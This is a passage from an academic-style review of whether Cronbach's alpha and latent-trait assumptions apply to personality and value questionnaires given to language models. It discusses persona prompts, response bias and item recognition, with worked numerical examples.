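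Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued from 1916 onwards that Spearman's pattern didn't require a latent trait. He supposed that the mind contains very many small independent elements, later known as bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If there are N bonds, each with a variance of 1, and each test adds up a random share p of them, the variance of a test is pN. Two tests share p²N bonds on average, so their expected covariance is p²N and their expected correlation is p²N/pN, or p. If every test draws on a fifth of the bonds, the correlations will be about .20, and a scale of ten such tests will have an alpha of about .71.

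Factor analysis would not distinguish many unrelated bonds from a single general factor. If tests i and j draw on shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the bonds, their expected correlation is √pᵢ × √pⱼ. A one-factor model with loadings √pᵢ and √pⱼ predicts the same correlation. A researcher could fit that model, find an excellent fit and estimate a "general factor" for every respondent, although the data came from thousands of unrelated bonds.

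In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and a child who reads more picks up more words. In a simplified version, each ability settles at a level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + cΣxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, the sum runs over all the other abilities, and c is the strength of the help. Suppose that there are ten abilities, that the Kᵢ are independent and equally variable, and that c is only .05. The abilities then correlate at .21, and alpha is .73. Network theories of personality work in a similar way. A man who goes to parties makes friends, his friends invite him to more parties, and "extraversion" is a name for the resulting cluster of habits.

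A high alpha therefore doesn't require a common cause. A realist can accept this and reply that Thomson and van der Maas have described a world with no general intelligence to measure, where the total score is only a summary, as socioeconomic status is. The score may still be useful in that world, but it doesn't estimate a common cause of the answers. The reply is fair, but a realist who makes it also concedes that alpha would be equally high whether or not general intelligence existed.

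### Differences between people and causes within them

Premise 2 is also ambiguous. A psychologist who claims that extraversion causes people's answers may mean that people answer differently because they differ in extraversion, or that extraversion is something inside each person that produces her answers. The one-factor model supports at most the first claim, as Borsboom and his co-authors argue even though they are realists about latent traits.

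They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. This account mentions perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. General intelligence is used to explain why Einstein scores higher than John. In the standard model, Einstein's own intelligence is constant, so it cannot vary with his answers.

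Borsboom and colleagues regard the reply that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent as a disguised comparison between Einstein and somebody else. Height doesn't have this problem, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller man could. A difference in height therefore has the same effect within one person as between two people. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this, and there are reasons to doubt that personality traits do. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by the methodologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues in which each simulated person's changes over time had a different factor structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. A simple model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well. They also cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf, who found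 that the five-factor structure of differences between people departs substantially from the structure of changes within a person.

Molenaar argued in 2004 that results about variation between people carry over to variation within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical model and the properties of that model do not change over time. Few psychological processes are likely to meet both conditions.

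Weinberger (2015) argued that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) restated the position that differences in the latent variable may cause differences in test scores even if the variable has no causal role in any one person. He also credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

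If premise 2 requires a trait at work inside each respondent, most human personality scores fail the requirement too, or at least nobody has shown that they meet it. The argument about language models would then prove too much, because it would make an alpha of .85 as uninformative among students as among simulated personas. A critic who wants to accept human scores but reject model scores has to rely instead on the claim about differences between respondents.

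Language models allow an experiment that is impossible with a human respondent. A researcher can change "shy" to "outgoing" in a persona description, leave every other word as it was, and give the questionnaire again. If the answers to all the extraversion items move together, she has evidence of a cause within a single simulated respondent, which most studies of people cannot offer. However, she has manipulated a sentence in a prompt, and calling this a trait of the model requires a separate argument.

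### The version of premise 2 that survives

Premise 2 is false as a claim about every informative use of alpha. Treating alpha as a lower bound on the share of systematic variance needs true scores, and treating it as a forecast for other items needs a domain of items, but neither use needs a trait that causes the answers. If premise 2 requires a cause within each respondent, it rules out using alpha on human questionnaires as well as on those given to models.

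The claim that a reliability coefficient presupposes a latent trait holds in a conditional form. Anyone who reads the score as a measurement of a named trait, such as extraversion, presupposes that respondents differ in something that exists apart from their answers and that these differences cause their answers to differ. The realist arguments support this conditional claim, and none of the alternatives undermines it, because Lord and Novick's true score is not extraversion, the domain average only summarizes answers, and a network theorist who calls the cluster "extraversion" no longer claims that it causes the answers.

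If language models have no traits, an alpha above .7 cannot support the claim that GPT-4 is high in extraversion or that a persona values security. It can still support the expectation that similar items would put the same respondents in roughly the same order. That may be enough for a developer who wants to pick the most sociable-sounding of 100 persona prompts. Most published comparisons of models with people make the stronger claim about traits, because they name the score after a human trait.

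Both claims concern differences between respondents, and with a language model it is not obvious who the respondents are. Peereboom and colleagues point out that a model could be analogous to a single average individual or, because it learned from the writing of many people, to a population. They assumed for their study that it was analogous to a population, since nobody can validate an instrument on one individual.

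## Which differences the coefficient counts when a language model answers

Researchers compute alpha from a table of ratings with a column for each item and a row for each respondent. In a study of people, each row is a person, but with a language model the researcher has to decide what a row represents. Alpha depends on how much the item ratings rise and fall together from row to row, so an alpha of .85 across 56 models reflects differences between models, while the same alpha across 56 runs of one model reflects differences between runs.

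### Four kinds of respondent

Some researchers count each model as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues did this with 56 models, counting the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 separately because each is a distinct trained system. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a values test in which a model reads replies to everyday questions and rates how similar each reply is to its own thoughts. They tested 44 models and reported alphas from .76 for tradition to .96 for power.

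A high alpha across models means that models with higher ratings than others on some items of a scale also tend to have higher ratings on the rest. This is useful for ranking models. However, the length of the scales may contribute a lot to the alphas on *Value Portrait*. In that test, 549 pairings of an item with one of the ten values met the criterion for a meaningful correlation, an average of about 55 items per value. With 55 items, a mean correlation between items of just over .05 is enough for an alpha of .76.

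There are also few models to test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates scores across 25 of them. With 25 respondents and ten items, an alpha of .70 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .49 to .85 if the respondents are independent, but models from the same family hardly are.

Other researchers give one model many persona prompts and count each persona as a respondent, as Sühr and colleagues did with their 100 short descriptions. A high alpha then means that a persona that has high ratings on some extraversion items tends to have high ratings on the others too.

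A third option is to repeat the same prompt and count each run as a respondent, as Peereboom and colleagues did with 401 runs per model. A high alpha across runs would mean that something changes from one run to the next and affects many items at once. Nothing can do this if the researcher asks each item in a fresh context and keeps the settings fixed, but in a single chat an early answer may shift the later ones.

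Varying the temperature between runs can also make ratings on different items rise and fall together. The item in the earlier example has an expected rating of 4 at temperature 0 and 3.6 at temperature 1. If most items on a scale shift in the same direction, runs at low temperatures will have higher totals, and alpha will count this as consistency.

Finally, researchers can vary the wording of the prompt. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. They rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark. A high alpha across such wordings would be a bad sign, because it would mean that a wording that raises the rating of one item also raises the others, so the total depends on how the prompt is worded.

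Jung and colleagues didn't compute alpha, because they considered it unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. They reported the share of answers that stayed the same, which suits their purpose better. If reversing the options raised every rating by one point, that share would be zero, but alpha across the 17 models would not change.

The table gives one study for each kind of respondent. The last column applies whether or not the study computed alpha.

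| What differs between rows | Design | Respondents | What a high alpha would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Meyer and colleagues: each model in its default state | 56 models | Models that rate some items highly, relative to other models, rate the rest highly too |
| Persona prompt | Sühr and colleagues: one short description per questionnaire | 100 personas per model | Characters that rate some items highly, relative to other characters, rate the rest highly too |
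| Run | Peereboom and colleagues: one prompt, repeated at random temperatures | 401 runs per model | Something changes between runs and shifts many items together |
| Wording | Jung and colleagues: the original prompt and three variations | 4 wordings per model | Changes of wording shift many items together |

Some studies mix these sources. Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 simulated respondents by using every combination of 50 biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five answer formats. Their alphas therefore reflect differences between personas and differences between wordings, in unknown proportions. If the biographies had no effect but some answer formats drew higher ratings than others, alpha could still be high on a scale without reverse-keyed items, such as a PVQ-RR value. On a balanced scale, recoding the reversed items would cancel most of the effect. Because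 the design is a complete grid and the team has published its data, anyone could easily compute alpha across the 50 biographies for each wording separately, and across the 25 wordings for each biography.

### The same model at .91 and at 0

Suppose a model answers a ten-item extraversion scale under many persona prompts, with each item in a fresh context. Each rating is the sum of a constant, a persona effect shared by all ten items, and an independent random error. The persona effect has a variance of 1 across personas, and the error also has a variance of 1.

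Each item then has a variance of 2, and the ten item variances add up to 20. The persona effect enters the total ten times over, which gives it a variance of 10² × 1, or 100. The errors add another 10, so the total has a variance of 110. Alpha is

α = 10/9 × (1 − 20/110) = 10/11 ≈ .91

Now the researcher picks one of these personas and runs it repeatedly. The persona effect is the same every time, so only the errors vary. Each item has a variance of 1, the item variances add up to 10, and the total also has a variance of 10:

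α = 10/9 × (1 − 10/10) = 0

In practice, alpha would scatter around 0, usually falling between about −.35 and .25 with 100 runs. The model, the questionnaire and the amount of noise in each answer are the same as before. Two researchers could therefore report alphas of .91 and 0 for the same model, both calculated correctly.

The score is also equally precise in both cases. The average of ten ratings has an error variance of 1/10, so its standard error is about 0.32 points on the rating scale. This error is small compared with the differences between personas, but it makes up all the variance when there are no differences to detect. A developer can use the standard error to estimate how much a model's extraversion score will vary when the test is repeated. Alpha across runs doesn't measure this, because it will be near 0 whether the variation is small or large.

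To check whether scores are repeatable, researchers often use an intraclass correlation instead, which here is the share of score variance that lies between respondents rather than between repeated runs of the same respondent. *Measure what Matters* (2025) reports values above .86 for six personality traits when the same personas answered repeatedly. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) computes the coefficient for each scale it gives to its models.

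In the example, the intraclass correlation of the total is 100/110, or .91, the same as alpha. The two differ if personas have stable quirks on single items. Suppose one persona always rates "is talkative" unusually low, another does the same with a different item, and so on, so that quirks add a variance of 1 to each item. The total's variance rises to 120. The intraclass correlation is 110/120, or .92, because the quirks recur in every run. But alpha falls to .83, because a quirk on one item doesn't help predict the others. An intraclass correlation of .86 therefore doesn't imply an alpha of .86.

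### Answers that never vary

If a model gives exactly the same answers in every run, every item has a variance of 0, and so does the total score. Calculating alpha then means dividing 0 by 0, so alpha is undefined even though the model is perfectly consistent by any ordinary standard.

Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied their answers so little that Sühr and colleagues could not run a factor analysis. To get around this, they set the model's answer to the first question to one of the five options and asked the other 59 questions in the same chat. This created some variance, but the respondents now differed in an answer that the researchers had chosen for them. Peereboom and colleagues had to drop GPT-4-Turbo from their factor analysis because its answers to some items on both questionnaires never varied.

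Alpha can still be computed when a few items are constant. These items add nothing to either variance but still count towards the number of items, which slightly changes the result. If two of ten items are constant and the other eight behave as in the example above, alpha is .86 with the constant items and .89 without them. But methods based on correlations cannot handle constant items. Serapio-García and colleagues removed two items without variance for one of their PaLM models before computing its reliability.

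A single different answer can change alpha from undefined to 0. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two models rated someone called Person X on four items, from 1 to 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the lowest rating on all four items in 99.5 per cent of 210 responses, and the paper gives no alpha for it, citing zero item variance. But 99.5 per cent of 210 is 209, so one response differed, and the reported standard deviation of 0.02 matches a single rating of 2 on one item. Strictly calculated, alpha would then be 0, because no two items varied together. Neither an undefined alpha nor an alpha of 0 would mean that Claude's answers were inconsistent.

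Alpha is undefined when respondents don't differ from each other on any item. This missing variance is easy to confuse with a respondent who gives the same rating to every item. *An Information-Theoretic Alternative to the Cronbach's Alpha Coefficient of Item Reliability* (2015) calls such respondents "single minded" and points out that alpha is 1 if all of them answer this way. For example, if one respondent gives 2 to everything and another gives 4, every item ranks them identically. This requires that respondents don't all repeat the same number, and it may not hold once reverse-keyed items are recoded. Five of Meyer's 56 models repeated one number throughout the personality test.

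### Variance that comes from the prompts

Researchers have a practical reason to use persona prompts, because a model without personas may give little or no usable variance. Serapio-García and colleagues included biographies partly to "create necessary variation in responses". Jung and colleagues object that the results may then depend on which personas the researchers chose.

The formula supports the objection. In the ten-item example, if the persona effect has a variance of v and the error variance stays at 1, alpha is

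α = 10v / (10v + 1)

Alpha is .91 when v is 1. With blander personas, it falls to .71 when v is 0.25 and to .50 when v is 0.1. With more extreme personas and v at 4, it would be .98. A researcher could therefore move the same model from "poor" to "excellent" by rewriting the persona descriptions, without making any answer less noisy.

Alpha also depends on the sample when the respondents are people. An extraversion scale will usually have a lower alpha among sales staff than among adults in general, because sales staff differ less in extraversion. But a psychologist who studies British adults can try to draw a representative sample and find out how much its members differ in extraversion. There is no population of personas to sample in this way. Mercer's team matched the characters' occupations to a census, which determines how many of them should be nurses but not how outgoing the nurses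 should be.

How much a prompt determines the model's answers also depends on whether it mentions the trait being measured. In a separate experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues requested nine levels of a trait, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". If alpha were computed across prompts like these, the researcher would have dictated the differences between respondents, and a high alpha would mainly show that the model can follow an instruction across ten or sixty items. Their reliability study used biographies with lines such as "My favorite holiday is Halloween", which don't state how extraverted anyone is. Any consistent difference in extraversion between these characters has to come partly from associations the model has learned, for instance between Halloween and parties.

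Researchers can reasonably use persona prompts to test a questionnaire, much as a manufacturer tests a thermometer in baths of known temperature. In both cases, the tester creates differences on purpose to find out whether the instrument registers them. But the persona test covers only the characters, and the assistant that answers without a persona prompt is not one of them. An alpha of .91 across personas therefore doesn't show that the assistant's own extraversion score means anything, just as a thermometer's performance in the baths doesn't show that some other object has a temperature it can measure.

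Alpha across personas can also be high when the differences between them are unrealistically small. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulates people's attitudes to retirement, warns that a high alpha combined with unusually small item variances is a sign of stereotyped respondents, whose answers rise and fall together but cover a narrower range than people's. Suppose the persona effect has a variance of 0.25 and the error a variance of 0.05. Each item's variance is then about a seventh of what it was in the original example, but alpha rises from .91 to .98. The ratings of Person X show a milder version of this pattern. GPT-4o had an alpha of .88, close to the .92 found in people, but the standard deviation of its average ratings was 0.33, against 1.41 for people. Researchers who report alpha for simulated respondents should therefore also report the item variances, alongside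 those of a human sample.

When the variance comes from prompted personas, alpha also depends on the model. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 100 persona descriptions, with each item in a fresh context, and found an average alpha of .70 for GPT-3.5 and .90 for GPT-4. The descriptions were identical, so the difference must come from how the two models used them. GPT-4's alpha could be higher because it inferred more accurately what each character would be like, or because the descriptions shifted its answers in some other way that was common to many items.

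## High reliability without the intended trait

Alpha uses only the average covariance between items, so a researcher has to look at individual items to learn why GPT-4's answers rise and fall together across personas. Sühr and colleagues did this in their 2023 study, revised in 2024. Newer language models have replaced the three they tested, but the study is still a clear case of good alphas alongside factor models that failed.

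They gave the 100 persona descriptions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and asked the BFI-2 items either all in one chat or each in a new one. The table shows averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Setting | Alpha | CFI, one factor | RMSEA, one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | One chat | .94 | .49 | .65 |
| Llama 2 personas | Fresh context | .85 | .47 | .33 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | One chat | .72 | .74 | .10 |
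| GPT-3.5 personas | Fresh context | .70 | .51 | .17 |
| GPT-4 personas | One chat | .92 | .78 | .13 |
| GPT-4 personas | Fresh context | .90 | .74 | .18 |
| People | Published sample | .87 | .79 | .13 |

All six alphas for the models are at least .70. The highest, .94, comes from the data with the largest RMSEA, which is more than ten times the usual cut-off of .06. Every CFI is far below .95.

Sühr and colleagues concluded that alpha is not interpretable as reliability when the factor model fails. But the one-factor model fits people's answers about as badly as it fits GPT-4's answers in one chat, so by the same rule the human alpha of .87 is not interpretable either. Adding three facets and a general tendency to agree largely fixed the fit for people, whereas the software found no solution when fitting this expanded model to any of the language models' data. That is weaker evidence than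 it may seem, because with 100 respondents a complicated factor model can fail to converge without being wrong.

Adding the facets alone lowered GPT-4's CFI from .78 to .55. However, the researchers had fixed the correlations between facets at zero, so this version could not account for anything that the items about sociability, assertiveness and energy have in common. A drop would be expected if something influenced all twelve items, but it doesn't show what that influence is.

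The loadings are more informative. The researchers summarised the ratings with five components, using a method related to exploratory factor analysis. In people, the items group by trait, and the reverse-keyed ones load with the opposite sign. None of the three models showed this pattern in any setting, and only GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items at all, to a limited extent. In the other two, a persona that raised the rating of an item about being talkative could easily raise the rating of one about being quiet too.

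The same tendency appeared without personas. On a 50-item Big Five test, Sühr and colleagues recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from that of the forward-keyed items. Someone who answers 5 to every item scores 5 − 1 = 4. The average was close to 0 among about a million people who had taken the test online, but it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of people, which is unusually high but still within the human range.

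Llama 2's alpha was even higher with no characters. In the runs that initially differed only in the first answer, which the researchers had set, its alpha was .96, compared with .67 for GPT-3.5 and .65 for GPT-4.

### A trait and a bias in one equation

Meyer and colleagues put this kind of influence into a measurement model. They tested 56 models, 46 with openly available weights and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4 that they queried in April and May 2026. They used 29 instruments, by which they mean scales or tasks that each measure one trait or facet. Five were the traits of the long IPIP-NEO, and 24 concerned attitudes to risk, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, they had personality data from 20,993 people and risk data from 1,507. Their equation for the answer of respondent i to item j is

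xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, and εᵢⱼ is random error. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias bᵢ shifts all of a respondent's answers up if it is positive and down if it is negative.

Suppose someone has a neuroticism of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0.5. Her expected answer to "I worry about things" is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and to "I keep my cool" it is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Without the bias, the answers would be 4 and 2. The trait moves the two answers apart, while the bias moves both up. If a scale has only forward-keyed items, the two influences are indistinguishable.

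The equation also applies to tasks. If the risky lottery is option A in one problem and option B in another, a respondent who likes risk will choose A and then B, while one that favours the letter B will choose B both times. Meyer and colleagues call the share of items on which trait and bias work against each other *response orthogonality*. On a questionnaire, it depends on the proportion of reverse-keyed items and is greatest when half the items are reversed.

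### Comparing forward and reversed items

The equation leads to a simple test. Before recoding, a respondent's average over the forward-keyed items should be about θᵢ + bᵢ, and over the reverse-keyed items about 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of these two averages across respondents is

σ²_b − σ²_θ

where σ²_b is the variance of the bias and σ²_θ the variance of the trait. A negative correlation between the averages therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ more in bias. When there are enough items for random error to average out, the correlation ρ also gives the share of this variance that comes from bias, which is (1 + ρ)/2.

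The correlation ranged from −.69 (agreeableness) to −.82 (neuroticism) in people, and from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) in the models. Bias thus accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance among people and 81 to 90 per cent among models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number throughout still left the models' correlations between +.55 and +.74.

These percentages describe differences between respondents. If all 56 models were equally and extremely agreeable, the trait variance would be zero and the bias share 100 per cent, despite each model's high agreeableness. But the models' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions, so a strong shared disposition is unlikely to explain the percentages.

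Researchers can also estimate trait and bias for a single model. Suppose its average rating, before recoding, is 3.9 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between the averages, added to the midpoint, gives a trait estimate of 3.2. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives a bias estimate of 0.7. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a neuroticism score of 3.9, while using only the reverse-keyed items would give 2.5 after recoding. Meyer and colleagues found such gaps in all the models and warn that anyone could manufacture a psychological profile by selecting items.

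### What bias does to alpha

Suppose a scale has ten items and the respondents do not differ in the trait. Their biases have a variance of 1, and each rating has an independent error with a variance of 1. If all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is about .91. This is the same value as when the persona effect had this variance, because alpha does not depend on which common influence makes the ratings vary together.

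Now suppose five of the items are reverse-keyed. After recoding, the bias raises five ratings and lowers the other five by the same amount, so it cancels out of the total. Only the errors remain, and the variance of the total is 10. Each item has a variance of 2 (1 from the bias and 1 from the error), which gives

α = 10/9 × (1 − 20/10) ≈ −1.11

The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures. In the last column, the respondents also differ in a trait with a variance of 1.

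| Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Alpha with bias only | Alpha with bias and trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | .91 | .95 |
| 9 | 1 | .81 | .92 |
| 8 | 2 | .63 | .88 |
| 7 | 3 | .26 | .85 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.11 | .81 |

When only one of ten items is reverse-keyed, alpha is still above .7 even if there is no trait to measure. With equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, alpha is high only if the trait is present.

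Sühr and colleagues report an alpha of .94 for Llama 2 but don't say whether they recoded the reverse-keyed items before computing it. The BFI-2 has six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items per trait, so a pure habit of agreeing should make alpha negative after recoding. Without recoding, the .94 may largely measure how much the personas differed in their tendency to agree with any item.

### Consistency across the 29 instruments

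Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average on scales keyed entirely or almost entirely in one direction, with alphas from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation after recoding was about zero, and some alphas were negative, including −.52 on one behavioural task.

Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the mean correlation between items for the models. A researcher could therefore predict how consistent the models would look from the scoring key, knowing almost nothing about what the instrument was meant to measure. In people, the correlation was −.41. People were less consistent than the models on one-directional scales and more consistent on balanced ones.

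The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 when the researchers reversed the order of the options, asked the items in one chat or used token probabilities. It was about equally strong in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models sometimes mishandle, but leaving out the personality items with negations changed the correlations between forward and reversed averages by at most .08.

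But alpha can be high even when the mean correlation between items is near zero. Suppose a balanced scale has 60 items, and the variance is 0.15 for the trait, 0.85 for the bias and 1 for the error. The averages of the forward and reversed items then correlate at about +.68, as Meyer and colleagues found for neuroticism. Once the reversed items are recoded, the mean correlation between items is only .07. Alpha is still .81, because the bias cancels out of the total score and the trait accounts for 90 per cent of the remaining variance.

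Even when bias dominates the individual answers, the total score on a long, balanced scale could reflect small but real differences between models. The paper's title calls models' apparent profiles "largely a measurement artifact", a claim that is most convincing for scales keyed in one direction.

Such scales are common, and researchers still judge them by the threshold. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, two questionnaires had alphas above .7 and two others fell well short. The researchers inferred that some human scales transfer well to models "at first glance" and that others may need adapting. They would first have to rule out that the questionnaires differed in their balance of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, because response bias alone could then produce such a difference in alpha.

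Value questionnaires are particularly exposed to this bias, since all the items on the PVQ-RR are keyed in the same direction. If bias and error each have a variance of 1 and respondents don't differ in their values, the three hedonism items correlate at .50 and have an alpha of .75. Subtracting each respondent's mean rating, the usual correction, removes the bias and lowers alpha to about −.06. Researchers should therefore also compute alpha on the corrected ratings, especially when comparing models. The strength of the bias on value items is unknown, because Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk.

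### Where the bias comes from and how far it reaches

More capable models were less biased, but size alone made little difference. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased on every personality trait, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased, with a typical bias that matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

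Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average human respondent, to remove the noise in individual answers, and found more bias in the proprietary models by that standard. But averaging over thousands of people also cancels biases in opposite directions, so the comparison with individual people seems fairer. Either way, the figure of 81 to 90 per cent overstates the case against high alphas for the best models, because most of the 56 models were small or medium-sized open ones.

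The cause of the bias is unknown. A habit of agreeing would fit the results of Sühr and colleagues, but not those of the larger panel, where the bias went in both directions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they preferred to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The bias isn't random, though. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, but less so between questionnaires and tasks.

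Models can also differ in ways that a general bias does not explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words on 14 dimensions, such as how moral or exciting the words are. Between 4.8 and 34 per cent of the variance came from how particular models rated particular words, rather than from judgements the models shared or each model's general lean towards high or low ratings. These differences formed coherent patterns across dimensions. They are evidence of something stable and specific to each model, but not of extraversion or any other trait from a human questionnaire.

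Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to post-trained models run at temperature 0. They also note that their equation leaves out differences in how easy items are to endorse and tendencies to choose extreme or middle options. They consider 56 models a small sample for studying individual differences, and ten proprietary models too few for standard statistical tests.

They also tested each model only in its default state, without personas. This limit matters most for published alphas, because many of them come from personas, and a good persona prompt may well add real differences in how respondents react to an item's content. Sühr and colleagues' loadings suggest that personas do not remove the problem, at least in older models. Reporting the correlation across personas between average scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would show how large the problem is,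 and balanced keying is an obvious candidate for a reporting standard.

A negative correlation between forward and reversed items does not prove that a test measures the intended trait. In the equation, θ stands for anything that makes a respondent answer the two kinds of item in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues point out that socially desirable answering would count as trait variance, because a model that presents itself favourably will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is rude.

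### Recognising what a test measures

A model could also answer consistently because it recognises what the items measure. Suppose it infers from a persona description that a character is shy, recognises all twelve extraversion items and answers each one as a shy person should. Alpha would be high even on a balanced scale, where half the items are reversed, because the model would handle the reversed items correctly.

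Language models can recognise what a questionnaire item measures and choose answers that produce a given score. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 40-item PVQ. Given an item and a list of the traits or values on the questionnaire, the models matched them with an average F1 of .94. (F1 penalises both wrong and missed matches, and its best value is 1.) Guessing would score about .20 on the Big Five. When asked how many points each answer option earns, including on reverse-keyed items, GPT-5 was off by 0.01 points on average. When told to choose the answer that would produce a given score, it missed by 0.10 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

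The researchers describe this as contamination, meaning that the models saw the questionnaires in their training data. Their evidence that models remember the wording is weaker. When they gave the models an item's number and asked for its text, the average similarity to the real item was .31, about the same as for a generic definition of the trait (.32). GPT-5 did better, at .56, but most models probably don't need to remember a questionnaire to recognise what it measures, since anyone who knows the word "agreeableness" can tell that an item about having a forgiving nature belongs to it.

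A model's ability to recognise a trait when asked doesn't show that it uses that ability when it fills in a questionnaire. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that it does by comparing eight open models' answers to established questionnaires with their behaviour on *Value Portrait*, the test built from replies to everyday questions. This time, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five candidate replies to a question, rather than asking it to rate them. Earlier human ratings had linked many of the replies to values or personality traits.

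For each model, they computed the share of the variation in item scores that depends on which trait or value an item belongs to. Unlike alpha, this share is calculated from one model's item scores, without a sample of respondents, but researchers often cite the same kind of consistency as a sign of stable dispositions. It averaged .49 on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and .53 on the 40-item PVQ, compared with .09 and .23 if the items were grouped at random. For the probabilities the models assigned to the *Value Portrait* replies, it was no higher than chance. The models were also poor at recognising what the replies measured, with an average F1 of .09, compared with .69 to .83 for the questionnaires.

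Song and colleagues then rewrote the questionnaire items to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five Inventory, the share fell from .49 to .24, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ, it fell from .53 to .43, but it fell in only five of the eight models and the drop was not statistically significant.

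They also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuning raised the share on the original PVQ items from .42 to .61 but made no difference on the rewritten ones. This is what one would expect if post-training teaches models how to answer when they can tell which value an item is about, but four pairs of models are too few to establish that.

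This is suggestive evidence for recognition, but it has some weaknesses. The rewritten items describe narrower and more extreme behaviour, which would probably make people's answers less consistent too. Longer replies are less probable whatever values they express, which could hide real consistency among the *Value Portrait* replies, though the two methods still ranked a model's values differently after a correction for length. The replies are also only loosely connected to the values. When the researchers used human ratings instead of probabilities, the share was .08, above the chance level of .02 but far below what the questionnaires produced in models.

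The same study included personas defined by sex, age, politics or education. On the 40-item PVQ, these personas changed the models' value profiles in much the same direction as the differences between the corresponding groups in the European Social Survey. The average similarity was .60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It was −.03 for the probabilities of everyday replies. A high alpha across such personas could therefore reflect what a model has learned about how old or right-wing people fill in questionnaires, without a corresponding change in how it replies to users.

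People can also tell what most questionnaire items are about, so recognition alone does not make a test invalid. But people's scores also predict something beyond the questionnaire. In the *Value Portrait* data, participants felt that a reply was closer to their own thinking when it matched their questionnaire profile. This held even for participants whose answers the researchers had not used to link replies to values. The evidence so far is less encouraging for models, even on scales written for them. The scales in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* had alphas of at least .93, but models' scores correlated at only .09 on average with human ratings of the models' behaviour.

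## Low reliability as noise

Alphas for language models can also fall far below .7. The simplest explanation is that a model has a disposition, such as a tendency to put security before pleasure, but random or irrelevant influences obscure it. On this reading, a low alpha is a fault in the measurement, which a researcher can correct by taking more measurements, whose average should reflect the disposition.

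### What could blur an answer

At any temperature above 0, answers vary by chance from run to run. If every item has a fresh context, these errors are independent, so they weaken the correlations between items and lower alpha. Sampling noise is the easiest kind to remove, since a researcher can run each item many times or calculate the expected rating from the token probabilities.

If a model writes out its reasoning first, sampling also affects the reasoning that leads to the answer. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* that answers to the same item generally varied more when models reasoned, even though most of these models assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave.

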